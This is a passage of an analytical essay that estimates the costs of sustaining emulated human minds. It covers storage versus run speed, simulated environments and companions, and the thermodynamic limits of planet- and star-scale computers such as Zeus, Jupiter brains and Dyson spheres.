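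Guarding stored minds may be harder than storing them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a possible economy of emulated minds, or "ems". He expects most ems to fear mind theft, because a thief with a copy could enslave or torture it, or extract its secrets. Extra backups protect a person from being lost but give thieves more copies to target. Encryption would help, but someone would then have to guard the keys as carefully as the minds.

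The archive also grows if its keepers never delete old copies. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If eight billion people did this at ordinary speed and kept every full copy, they would add 3.4 × 10^30 bytes a year, which would fill about 5,400 cubic metres at molecular density. Saving only the changes would take much less space, but the archive would still grow for as long as people lived. It would stay the same size if it held only everyone's latest state.

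### Speed as a price

A mind can also be run slowly instead of being paused. Hanson argues that the cost of running an uploaded mind is roughly proportional to its speed, at least from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He reasons in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the brain works in parallel, using cells that change far more slowly than electronic circuits. A faster mind therefore needs more hardware working at once, and a slower one can share its hardware with others. A thousand minds running at a thousandth of human speed could take turns on the processors that one mind uses at human speed.

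Uploaded minds could not share memory, because each consists of a different 4 petabytes of data. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains why this sets a minimum cost for running a mind, however slowly. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs twice the computing but about the same memory. Halving a mind's speed therefore nearly halves its total cost as long as computing is the main expense. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves very little. Hanson calls the speed at which the two costs are equal the base speed, and expects few uploaded minds to run much below it.

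At present prices, running one mind in real time would cost around $40,000 an hour on rented chips. Storing it, at 4 petabytes, would cost about $110 an hour at the standard cloud rate of about $20 per terabyte per month.

| Speed | Time lived per calendar year | Computing ($/hour) | Storage ($/hour) | Total ($/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 1 year | 40,000 | 110 | 40,110 |
| 1/100 | 3.7 days | 400 | 110 | 510 |
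| 1/1,000 | 8.8 hours | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| 1/10,000 | 53 minutes | 4 | 110 | 114 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 0.04 | 110 | 110 |

At a thousandth of ordinary speed, this person costs about 270 times less than at full speed. The cost doesn't fall a thousandfold because most of what remains is storage, and slowing the person another tenfold would save only another quarter. Storing the mind and running it cost the same at about 1/360 of ordinary speed.

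These figures assume that a slowed mind can be stored mostly on ordinary drives. That is impossible at full speed, because even an event-driven emulation has to move about 11 petabytes of synapse data every second. At a thousandth of the speed, it only has to move about 11 terabytes a second, and a few chips could load one part of the brain at a time. If the whole mind had to stay in the chips' fast memory, it would need as many chips as at full speed, and slowing it down would save almost nothing.

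Hanson's own floor is far lower. He asked Grace for the ratio between the cost of storing a brain state and the cost of running it at human speed, and reported the answer in another post on his blog, *The Ghosts Of Em*. Plausible values ran from 10^-14 to 10^-6, with a middle estimate of 10^-10. At 10^-10 of human speed, someone alive since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year. Buying drives instead of renting cloud storage might lower the floor in the table to around 1/10,000 of human speed, but this is still a hundred times faster than the top of Hanson's range.

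The result depends heavily on what a brain is assumed to need. The floor is lower if each mind needs more computing or less storage. Hanson was reassured that the ratio between computing and storage prices had changed little in four decades, but a civilization with planet-sized computers may face very different prices. If it had plenty of matter and little energy, cold storage would cost almost nothing and minds could usefully run very slowly. If matter were scarce instead, the floor would be higher.

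Running a mind slowly lowers its cost per calendar year, but not its cost per year of experience. An hour of experience takes the same amount of computation at any speed, and at slower speeds the mind has to be stored for longer while that computation is done. At the prices in the table, an hour of experience costs about $40,000 at full speed and $150,000 at a thousandth of full speed. A host with a small income and a very long future might accept the higher cost, but a host with a fixed stock of energy would get fewer hours of experience from it by running minds slowly, unless slower or colder hardware also used less energy per operation.

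### Retiring slowly

Hanson expects ems to need a cheap retirement. He thinks minds become less flexible with experience, so after a few centuries of subjective time ems can no longer compete with younger ones. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, says that instead of being erased, an em with investments could live very slowly on the income, or it could archive itself.

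Running slowly is dangerous because the outside world keeps going at its usual pace. At a thousandth of ordinary speed, 80 years of experience take 80,000 calendar years, and the computers have to survive all of them. If some disaster had a 1 percent chance of destroying the hardware each year, a retiree could expect to last about a century, which would feel like five weeks. A retiree would also find it hard to object to anything, since a one-day vote would feel like 86 seconds. Hanson compares slow ems to ghosts, because they are real and can talk, with some trouble, but everyone else can usually ignore them.

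Sandberg describes Freeman Dyson's proposal that life could survive forever in an open, cooling universe by thinking more and more slowly. Erasing a bit takes less energy as the temperature falls, so a finite amount of energy could support an unlimited amount of thought. Memory would still be a limit, because a finite region can be in only a finite number of states, and a mind confined to that region would eventually start repeating itself. More fundamentally, Sandberg notes that organized structures may become impossible in the long run if the universe's expansion accelerates.

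### Whether a stored person is still there

One answer is that a stored person has survived. People lose consciousness under anaesthesia and wake up as themselves, and an upload restarted after a thousand years would remember the moment before the pause as if it had just happened. Zanichelli and colleagues describe, but do not adopt, a view that fits this answer, in which identity lies in the long-term memories and personality held in the brain's structure rather than in passing moods and hormone levels. People can lose limbs or have a cochlea replaced and remain who they were. If this view is right, a good enough file contains everything that makes someone a particular person. On the opposing view, identity also depends on the original body, whose chemistry shapes temperament and whose build shapes learned skills, so the file would have to describe the body too.

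Running a mind slowly raises fewer doubts than storing it. The program goes through the same steps in the same order, and the emulated person can't feel the gaps between them. If an emulation is conscious at full speed, there is little reason to deny that it is conscious at a thousandth of that speed.

The other answer is that a file isn't alive, because it has no experiences. If nobody ever restarts it, the person is no better off than a dead one. Even Moravec's pattern identity requires a process as well as a pattern, and a file has only the pattern. Extremely slow minds come close to the same condition. For them, as Grace puts it, "immortality looks a lot like dying". At Hanson's middle estimate for the floor, a thousand calendar years would feel like three seconds.

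Hanson tries to describe the economy of ems without settling such questions. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objected that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". The reviewer at Reason questioned Hanson's related claim that deleting a copy made a few hours ago could usually count as a small loss. Prices can show how cheaply a host could store the files, but whether storing them keeps anyone alive depends on the questions Hanson sets aside.

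Storage is still worth a great deal to someone who would otherwise die, because a host can restart a stored mind. But its value depends on how likely a restart is, and therefore on who controls the archive and what they intend.

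## The cost of the virtual world around a mind

Unlike a stored mind, a running mind needs a simulated body and a world. Simulating the world could take more computing resources than running the mind, because the world is so much larger.

### Computing only what people notice

A simulator that followed every atom in a landscape would use nearly all its computation on details nobody observes. Bostrom proposed computing only as much of the world as its inhabitants could notice. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. It can store a distant galaxy as a highly compressed description, because people near Earth can observe only a few of the galaxy's properties. Ordinary objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation, but the program can generate their fine structure when somebody looks through a microscope. That detail has to look plausible, but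 it rarely has to be consistent with the unobserved parts, because the viewer usually can't check it against them.

Video games already calculate only the walls the player can see, as *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) points out.

Bostrom estimated that the human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits a second. This is tiny compared with the activity of the brain, so he used the computing needed for the brain as his estimate for the whole person. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, objected that 10^8 bits a second measures only the size of the result, and that working out the right bits could take far more computing. They wrote that, by Bostrom's reasoning, chess would be easy to solve because a game has only three possible outcomes.

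The bandwidth of the senses doesn't limit how much computation a virtual world needs, but it does leave a generous allowance. If a mind takes 10^18 operations a second and its senses receive 10^8 bits a second, a host could spend ten billion operations on each bit before the world took as much computing as the brain.

### The environment as a multiplier

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard represent the world by a factor they call C_Env, the computing needed for an average person's environment divided by the computing needed for that person's mind. The total is then

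total computing = number of minds × computing per mind × (1 + C_Env)

A C_Env of 0.01 adds 1 percent to the computation needed to run the brains, while a C_Env of 1,000 raises the share of computing used for upkeep to about a thousand times what the brains alone would require.

C_Env has no settled value because it depends on what the simulation is for. If the simulated world has physics like ours at every scale, C_Env is so large that even an extremely powerful computer could not support many people. Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10^80 FLOP/s. If eight billion minds each need 10^18 FLOP/s, that makes C_Env about 10^52. If the level of detail varies, C_Env is much smaller most of the time and rises when someone does an experiment that depends on microscopic physics. It can be smaller still in worlds built for tourism,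 games or escapism, where the builder can choose the laws of physics that are easiest to compute.

A world for uploaded people belongs with the last group, mainly because its residents know where they are. Bostrom's simulators have to keep up an illusion. He suggested that they could edit memories, track everyone's beliefs to see when more detail was needed, or go back a few seconds after an error and run the scene again. Rerunning a scene repeats the computation for every brain in it as well as for the scenery. A host with informed residents needs none of this. If the ripples on a pond look wrong, a resident may complain, but the world still serves its purpose. Residents who want to study real physics could use instruments in the outside world, which would take less computation than simulating matter in enough detail for research.

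An uploaded mind would need a convincing simulated body, because the brain evolved to control a body with a heartbeat, a sense of balance and hands that move when told to. Even residents who knew the body was simulated would be uncomfortable if it responded late or gave conflicting signals. The body also affects the brain through hormones, so a host would have to model some physiology, although probably only organs and blood chemistry rather than every cell. Nobody seems to have worked out how much computing a good enough body needs.

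### Computers inside the world

Bostrom made one exception to filling in detail on demand, for computers, because people design them so that unobserved microscopic events produce results they can check. A simulator can't invent the output of a long calculation, because someone might verify it, so it may have to simulate every computer continuously, down to the individual logic elements. He thought this was no problem, since our present computing power is negligible by the standards of a mature civilization. He added that simulating machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating nervous systems.

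The bitcoin network is a good test case because its machines search for rare numbers that anyone can check but nobody knows a shortcut for finding. Turchin and colleagues put its computing power at around 10^23 FLOP/s in 2019. Eight billion emulated minds at 10^18 FLOP/s each would use 80,000 times as much, so Bostrom's judgment holds for a world with roughly today's technology if the host doesn't simulate the hardware in detail.

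Simulating a computer inside the virtual world takes far more computation if the host simulates it in detail. An H100 chip contains 80 billion transistors and its clock ticks more than a billion times a second, so updating each transistor at each tick would take around 10^20 operations a second, a hundred times as many as the user's brain needs. The chip itself does only about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a host could run the user's program directly on its own hardware and show the result on a simulated screen, using about a thousandth of the computation the brain needs. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard mention this option, in which the outer computer intercepts a calculation and does it itself.

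Even so, the calculation has to happen somewhere, and this gives the one firm lower limit on C_Env in their paper. Suppose that a fraction f_Civ of the inhabitants own extremely advanced computers, that each computer could run R_Cal human minds, and that the owners devote a fraction f_Ded of their computing to simulations of their own. Then

C_Env ≥ f_Civ × f_Ded × R_Cal

If a kilogram of matter can perform at most 10^50 operations a second and a brain performs 10^16, a person with one kilogram of perfect computer has an R_Cal of 10^34. If one resident in a hundred had such a machine and used one percent of its capacity for simulations, C_Env would be at least 10^30. Bostrom also wrote, in the 2001 version of his paper, that simulating even one very advanced civilization might take too much computing power.

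For upkeep, the best approach is to give residents a fixed allowance for the computing they do on machines inside the virtual world. A host that promises to keep people alive doesn't have to give each of them a supercomputer. Alternatively, the host could use a constant amount of computing power and let the whole world slow down while the residents' machines were busy. Residents couldn't detect a uniform slowdown from their own clocks, but anyone in contact with the outside would soon notice.

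### What interactive worlds cost now

Bostrom expected experience with virtual reality to improve these estimates. Some of that experience now comes from world models, which are neural networks that generate a place frame by frame as the user moves through it. Turchin and colleagues distinguish simulations that compute physics from simulations that compute only what an observer experiences, and world models are close to the second kind. The computation they need depends mostly on how many people are viewing the world and hardly at all on its size.

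World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a model the company built that runs on a single H100 GPU. The model takes pictures of a scene and draws it from new viewpoints without building an explicit three-dimensional model. It stores each frame with the position and direction from which the user saw it. To draw the next frame, it retrieves only nearby frames, so a larger world doesn't increase the computation needed for each view. The scenes are static, and World Labs left moving worlds for later.

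Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that change as the user acts. The company limited early users to 60 seconds, and its researcher Fruchter explained in TechCrunch's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (2026) that during a session "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours". If the world needs one chip and the mind needs perhaps 20,000, C_Env would be 0.00005.

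Estimating from prices gives a higher figure. Google opened the next version, Genie 4, to developers in November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4*, reported a price of about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour, for 1280 by 720 pixel video with stereo sound. Renting chips for a mind would cost around $40,000 an hour, so the virtual world would add about 1 percent to that cost. Google's price may not be close to its costs, but 1 percent is a reasonable upper figure for video of this quality.

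A person living in a virtual world might want a much sharper picture than Genie 4 produces. World Labs calculated that 4K video at 60 frames a second would naively take more than 100,000 tokens (the units of output in such models) a second, compared with Genie 4's 5,760. At Genie 4's price per token, the sharper video would cost about $6,300 an hour, or 16 percent of the cost of running the mind, though tokens in different models aren't quite equivalent.

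An emulated eye probably doesn't need an image that is sharp everywhere. A screen does, because its maker doesn't know where the viewer will look, but a host simulating someone's eyes knows where they are pointed and could put the detail there. By Moravec's figures for the retina, two eyes send about 20 million signals a second to the brain, close to the 22 million pixels a second that Genie 4 draws.

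Consistency is a more serious shortcoming. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower, and reports that Google acknowledges such drift. 凤凰网 adds that Genie 4 is most coherent for the first 45 to 90 seconds, stops at 120, and can't reopen a world afterwards. It also takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to the keyboard, a delay that would be miserable for a mind controlling a virtual body. It doesn't simulate touch, taste, smell or balance. A virtual home for a thousand years would need all of these, as well as a lasting record of what it contains.

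The virtual world may not need too much memory. Recording everything that reaches a person's senses, at the full 10^8 bits a second, would take about 0.4 petabytes a year, a tenth of the size of a 4-petabyte mind. Moravec's allowance of 10^18 bits for a body and its surroundings would hold three centuries of this. An uncompressed record would outgrow the mind within about ten years, but people mostly see the same places again and again, so compression should shrink it enormously.

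All these percentages apply only to minds that need a lot of computation. If engineers could distill a person to 10^15 FLOP/s, the mind would need about one H100's worth of arithmetic, the same as the RTFM world, and C_Env would be near 1. Bostrom's claim that brains use most of the computation is therefore least secure for the most efficient emulations. Even so, running such a mind and its world together would take far less computation than running a detailed emulation with no world at all.

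### Shared and private worlds

A shared world has a common part, which records where everything is and what it is doing, and a separate part for each resident's view. Only the computation for the common part is divided among residents. If simulating weather, rivers and cities well took 10^21 FLOP/s, that would be as much as a thousand minds use. Divided among eight billion residents, it comes to about 10^11 FLOP/s each, roughly a ten-millionth of what one mind uses. A private world would need the full 10^21 FLOP/s for a single resident, so C_Env would be 1,000.

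A private world could skip most of this because only one person is ever looking. A river, for example, doesn't have to be simulated until the owner visits it. Private worlds also avoid arguments about how the world should be. Turchin and colleagues mention their co-author Roman Yampolskiy's proposal to give every human a "personal universe" as a way of making advanced AI safe. A private world can also slow down or pause along with its owner, whereas people who want to talk to each other in a shared world have to live at about the same speed.

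### The cost of company

Very few people would want a private world with nobody else in it. If the host supplies each resident with 1,000 companions, all complete emulated minds running continuously, each resident requires the upkeep of 1,001 minds. Simulating scenery and senses adds little by comparison. Eight billion residents would need eight trillion companions, which would raise an upkeep share of 10^-15 to about 10^-12.

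Turchin and colleagues discuss an arrangement from video games that needs less computing power, in which the other people are non-player characters, simple programs that the computer runs in detail only when the player meets them. To be convincing, a simulated friend of many years would have to be much cleverer than a game character. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities is a reasonable guess at the computing power such a friend would need. The table compares the options for a resident whose own mind takes 10^18 FLOP/s and who is with five companions at a time.

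| Companions | Added computing per resident (own mind = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 full minds, always running | 1,000 |
| 1,000 full minds, running only when the resident is there | 5 |
| 1,000 AI characters, always running | 1 |
| 1,000 AI characters, running only when the resident is there | 0.005 |
| Other residents of a shared world | 0 |

Pausing full minds between visits saves a lot of computing but treats them badly. Their lives would consist entirely of the resident's visits, and they would notice the missing weeks unless the host gave them false memories. Turchin and colleagues observe that producing consistent false memories also requires a simulation, so the host would still have to compute some of the missing time. If the companions are conscious, the host has brought people into existence, and it is hard to see why it should count them as part of somebody else's environment rather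 than as residents with their own claim to upkeep.

AI characters avoid this problem only if they aren't conscious. Turchin and colleagues allow that consciousness might be a general side effect of computation, in which case a character able to keep up a friendship for decades could well be conscious. If the characters have no experiences, the resident could live for centuries without meeting another conscious being. Some people might accept that, perhaps with occasional visits from other uploads.

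Residents of a shared world keep one another company, so a village of 1,001 uploaded people requires running only 1,001 minds and one village. Giving each resident a private copy of the village, with every neighbour fully emulated, would require running about a million minds.

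## How much computing a planet-sized or star-sized machine can supply

A planet has room for an enormous number of processors, but a civilization can run only as many as it can power and cool. Estimates for planet-sized and star-sized machines range from about 10^42 to more than 10^50 operations a second. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about heat.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

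The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Entropy depends on how many states a system could be in. If there are W of them, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2 and something else has to gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, which gives

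Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for up to 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

A colder computer needs less energy for each erasure but sheds heat more slowly. In space, heat can leave only as radiation, and a surface radiates in proportion to T^4. Since the heat per erasure is proportional to T, the number of bits a machine can erase each second rises as T^3. At 300 K it can erase a thousand times as many bits per second as at 30 K, though each erasure takes ten times the energy. A civilization would therefore want cold computers if it is short of energy, but hot ones if it is short of radiating surface.

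Size makes cooling harder still, because a ball's volume grows faster than its surface. Sandberg calculated that a solid computer giving off one watt per cubic metre could have a radius of at most 170 kilometres if its surface had to stay below 1,000 K. Real power densities could be far higher. In another of his examples, a cubic centimetre of molecular computer that erased each of its 10^12 bits 10^15 times a second would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporize. Billy Brown's 1999 estimate left out this problem.

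### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced the result, so information has been lost. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. With the third input set to 0, the third output is the AND of the other two, and the original inputs are still available. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logical circuit, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

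A computer made of such gates gradually fills its memory with intermediate results. The physicist Charles Bennett found a way to clear them. The computer keeps them all until it has copied out the answer, then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. According to Sandberg, this takes only slightly more time and memory than the original calculation.

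Some heat is still unavoidable. Correcting an error counts as an erasure, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a computer can delay the erasure by moving the damaged bit into spare memory, but it must eventually reset that memory. Preparing blank memory releases the same minimum heat, and so does taking in information from outside, since a computer can't run the outside world backwards to undo a measurement.

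Speed matters as well. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, describe a kind of friction in reversible computers, which shrinks as the gates run more slowly. Errors pull the other way if they arrive at a steady rate, because a slow operation leaves more time for them. If t is the time per operation, the heat per operation is roughly

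a/t + bt

where a depends on friction and b on the error rate. The total is lowest when t = √(a/b). Up to that point, slower gates release less heat per operation, but a computer needs more of them to do the same work each second. Reversible computing is therefore a way of saving energy by using more hardware. It should suit emulated minds fairly well, because a brain does an enormous number of slow things at once.

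### What one mind takes in watts

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips that might run one emulated mind would draw about 14 megawatts, enough for a small town. Most of those chips are needed only for their memory. Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic average for AI hardware in 2026, allowing for data movement, cooling and idle time. At that rate, 10^18 FLOP/s takes one megawatt.

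Some older estimates are much higher. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, or 700,000 times as much as the chips. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculated that this figure implied around 4 × 10^20 operations a second on the average computer of the time, or 10^22 on efficient graphics chips. Krauss therefore assumed a brain that was unusually hard to simulate.

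The lowest possible power depends on how many bits each operation erases. If it erases 100, then 10^18 operations a second at 300 K release at least

10^18 × 100 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 0.3 watts

The 100 bits are an assumption, roughly the number a computer loses by overwriting two 32-bit inputs and a 32-bit result. But a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers contains thousands of gates. If each gate lost a bit, the minimum power would be about 10 watts, close to what a brain uses.

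| How the mind runs | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| At the efficiency of the El Capitan supercomputer | 17 million |
| On 20,000 H100-class chips | 14 million |
| At Sharma's average for 2026 AI hardware | 1 million |
| As a biological brain | 20 |
| At the Landauer limit, 300 K, 100 bits per operation | 0.3 |

Reversible computing could reduce the last figure much further. Sandberg estimated how much information a brain's activity destroys, using a simple model in which the network loses about one bit whenever a neuron fires. With 10^11 neurons each firing once a second, erasing those bits at body temperature takes about 3 × 10^-10 watts. (His own figure is a little under half this, because he used too low a value for the Landauer limit.) He called the result a very weak bound. It excludes heat from friction and errors, and counts only the information a perfect machine would have to erase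 while simulating that simple model.

### What a kilogram could do in theory

The highest estimates of computing power have nothing to do with heat. Lloyd asked how fast a kilogram of matter could possibly compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

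2E/πħ operations per second

Lloyd set E to all the energy in the kilogram's mass, mc^2, or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among more gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

The computer needs to contain this energy but does not have to use it up, so the limit can be much higher than limits based on heat. If a one-kilogram computer ran at this speed and erased one bit per operation at room temperature, it would give off 1.6 × 10^30 watts, about 4,000 times the output of the Sun, so it would have to compute almost entirely reversibly.

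Real computers fall far short of the limit because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and does no computing. They also use a vast number of electrons to store each bit. For Lloyd's one-kilogram computer to use all its available memory, its matter would have to be converted into energy. In Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, he compares the result to "a plasma at a billion degrees Kelvin". Multiplying his limit by the mass of Jupiter gives 10^78 operations a second, but no known way of building a planet-sized computer would reach that rate.

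### Zeus, a cold planet

Sandberg's Zeus, a more practical design, is a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material, 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as massive as the Earth. By Sandberg's estimate, it could not be much larger, because gravity would crush the centre of a solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the maximum mass.

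Zeus's processors and memory form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, and the wiring between them fills the interior, which is almost all of its volume. Fusion reactors outside a radiation shield supply the power. Zeus runs at 4 K, slightly warmer than the 3 K sky, so it can shed only 10^10 watts, the output of a few large power stations. That allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second.

Sandberg nevertheless estimated that Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations a second. It would have to perform about 4 × 10^16 operations for every bit it erased, which is possible only with reversible computing and extraordinarily few errors. Memory errors would have to be just as rare. If Zeus held 10^47 bits, it could correct each bit only once every 12 million years. Sandberg relied on thick shielding and deep energy wells to keep errors down, and he expected communication between the processors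 to be a major source of heat.

The figure of 10^49 also seems to rest on an error. Sandberg divided the layer into nodes 0.3 millimetres across and counted 5 × 10^37 of them, but a layer of that depth has room for only about 5 × 10^28. At one operation per picosecond each, they would perform 5 × 10^40 operations a second. He added that each node would probably be a cluster of many processors, which could raise his total by up to 12 orders of magnitude. An increase that large would more than make up for the error, so 10^49 is still conceivable if enough processors fit in a node. The storage estimate is more reliable. The layer would hold about 7 × 10^45 bits if it were filled with the molecular memory Sandberg assumed, which is within a factor of 15 of his figure.

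This hardware would be little help for ordinary computing. If each operation erased 100 bits, Zeus could manage only 2.6 × 10^30 operations a second without warming above 4 K. It would make more sense to let it warm up, since at 300 K the same ball could erase about 600,000 times as many bits each second. Its builders would choose 4 K only if they expected to compute reversibly, and then the limits would be the amount of hardware, the speed of the gates and the error rate.

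### A warm planet the size of Jupiter

A Jupiter-sized machine at 300 K is a more cautious case, because it does not depend on reversible computing. Each square metre of its surface radiates 459 watts. Jupiter's surface is about 6.1 × 10^16 square metres, so the machine can shed 3 × 10^19 watts, enough for 10^40 bit erasures a second. If each operation erases 100 bits, it could perform about 10^38 operations a second. With hardware as efficient as Sharma's 2026 average, the machine would run at about 3 × 10^31 FLOP/s on the same power.

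The machine would use more than a million times as much power as humanity does today. Sunlight falling on a planet in Jupiter's orbit would supply only about 3 percent of that power, so the rest would have to come from fusion or from collectors closer to the Sun. Fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen would release enough energy to run the machine for roughly 10^15 years, but the processors would have to be made from other matter.

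Bostrom's paper on the simulation argument used a higher figure of 10^42 operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He took it from Bradbury (1999) and *Matrioshka Brains*, a manuscript that treats waste heat as one of the main problems for large computers. At 100 bits per operation and 300 K, the machine would release 2.9 × 10^23 watts, about 10,000 times what a Jupiter-sized ball can shed. Even at one bit per operation, it would release about a hundred times what the ball can shed.

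A planet's mass could still supply 10^42 operations a second if it were spread out. Engineers could spread Jupiter's matter over 10,000 times its present surface area, for example as a swarm of flat plates around the Sun, and still have about 3,000 tonnes for every square metre. The plates would need less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. Bradbury's figure is therefore reasonable for Jupiter's mass with ordinary computing at the Landauer limit, but a solid Jupiter brain could reach it only by computing reversibly at least part of the time.

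### Machines built around a star

Sandberg's Uranos is a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, where an unshielded object settles at about 395 K. He gave it 3 × 10^25 watts of usable power, which allows 7.9 × 10^45 erasures a second. This is 3 × 10^13 times as many as Zeus can perform, although he gives the ratio as 10^22. His power figure is also too low, because converting 30 percent of sunlight into work, as he assumed Uranos does, would yield 1.2 × 10^26 watts and allow about 3 × 10^46 erasures a second.

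The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated the maximum more carefully. He found that a sphere of computers around a star can erase

(4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T_star)

bits a second, where L is the star's output in watts, T is the temperature of the sphere's outer surface, and T_star is the temperature of the star's surface. The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 is there because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat passed on by contact. For the Sun and a sphere at 300 K, the formula gives 1.7 × 10^47 erasures a second. Such a sphere would lie a little beyond the orbit of Mars.

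A larger sphere would be colder and could erase more bits with the same sunlight, but Wright found that the erasure rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the material adds about 20 percent. Cooling the sphere from 300 K to 6 K would increase the rate 50-fold but take about six million times as much material. In 1999, Sandberg considered a shell this cold, 629 light-hours from the Sun, and dismissed it as far too large. A civilization with too little matter to surround its star would do best to put its collectors very close to the star, where the light is strongest, even though they would run hot.

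### Whether nested shells help

Wright's formula also undermines the case for the matrioshka brain. Multiplying out the terms that contain temperature leaves 1/T − 1/T_star. Suppose an inner shell at temperature T1 computes with the starlight and passes its waste heat to an outer shell at T2. Leaving out the factors that both shells share, their contributions are

(1/T1 − 1/T_star) + (1/T2 − 1/T1) = 1/T2 − 1/T_star

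This is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. Adding the inner shell moves some of the computing closer to the star but does not increase the total. If the engines are imperfect, inner shells reduce the total. The programmer Wei Dai had already raised a thermodynamic objection in December 1999, when he called the design "highly inefficient" in an exchange preserved in *Reversible computing & MBrains*.

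Nested shells do help if the computers are far less efficient than the Landauer limit. Today's chips use roughly the same energy per operation whether their waste heat leaves at 300 K or 100 K, so the amount of computing depends on the total work the shells can extract from the light. Wright calculated that five shells, ranging from 1,000 K to 10 K and each reusing the heat of the one inside it, could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell could do slightly less than the star's output. Infinitely many shells over the same range could do 5.4 times. The outermost shell, at 10 K, would be more than 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so even this modest gain would take an enormous amount of material.

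Bradbury's design therefore makes sense for a civilization that can build on an enormous scale but still has fairly crude computers. As its computers approached the Landauer limit, the inner shells would become useless.

### The supply with today's chips

Sharma instead asked what civilizations of different sizes could do with existing hardware. His Cognitive Kardashev Scale uses the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's categories, which rank civilizations by whether they use the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. To calculate how many operations a civilization can perform per second, Sharma multiplies its total power by the fraction it spends on computing and by the number of operations it gets from each joule.

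At 10^12 FLOP per joule, all the energy that humanity uses today would supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. A civilization using 10^16 watts, roughly the sunlight that reaches a planet, could have 10^28 FLOP/s, and one using the Sun's entire output could have 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP/s. Data centres used only about 0.24 percent of the world's primary energy in 2024, and Sharma estimates their AI computing at between 2 × 10^21 and 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

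The table compares the machines doing ordinary, irreversible computing. All but the last row assume the Landauer limit and 100 erased bits per operation.

| Machine | Power (watts) | Bit erasures per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus at 4 K | 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^30 |
| Jupiter-sized radiator at 300 K | 3 × 10^19 | 10^40 | 10^38 |
| Uranos at 395 K, with Sandberg's power figure | 3 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7.9 × 10^43 |
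| Dyson sphere at 300 K, by Wright's formula | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 1.7 × 10^45 |
| The Sun's whole output with 2026 AI hardware | 3.8 × 10^26 | not the limit | 3.8 × 10^38 |

Better hardware could increase the computing a star supplies by a factor of more than four million without reversible computing. A Jupiter-sized machine running at the Landauer limit would do about a quarter as much computing as today's chips could do with the Sun's entire power output.

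Supply and demand must be estimated for the same hardware. A mind that needs 14 megawatts on present chips would need a fraction of a watt on the computers in the first four rows. It would be a mistake to combine the power demand of a present-day emulation with the supply of a machine at the physical limit, or to compare a mind's ordinary operations with Zeus's reversible ones.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

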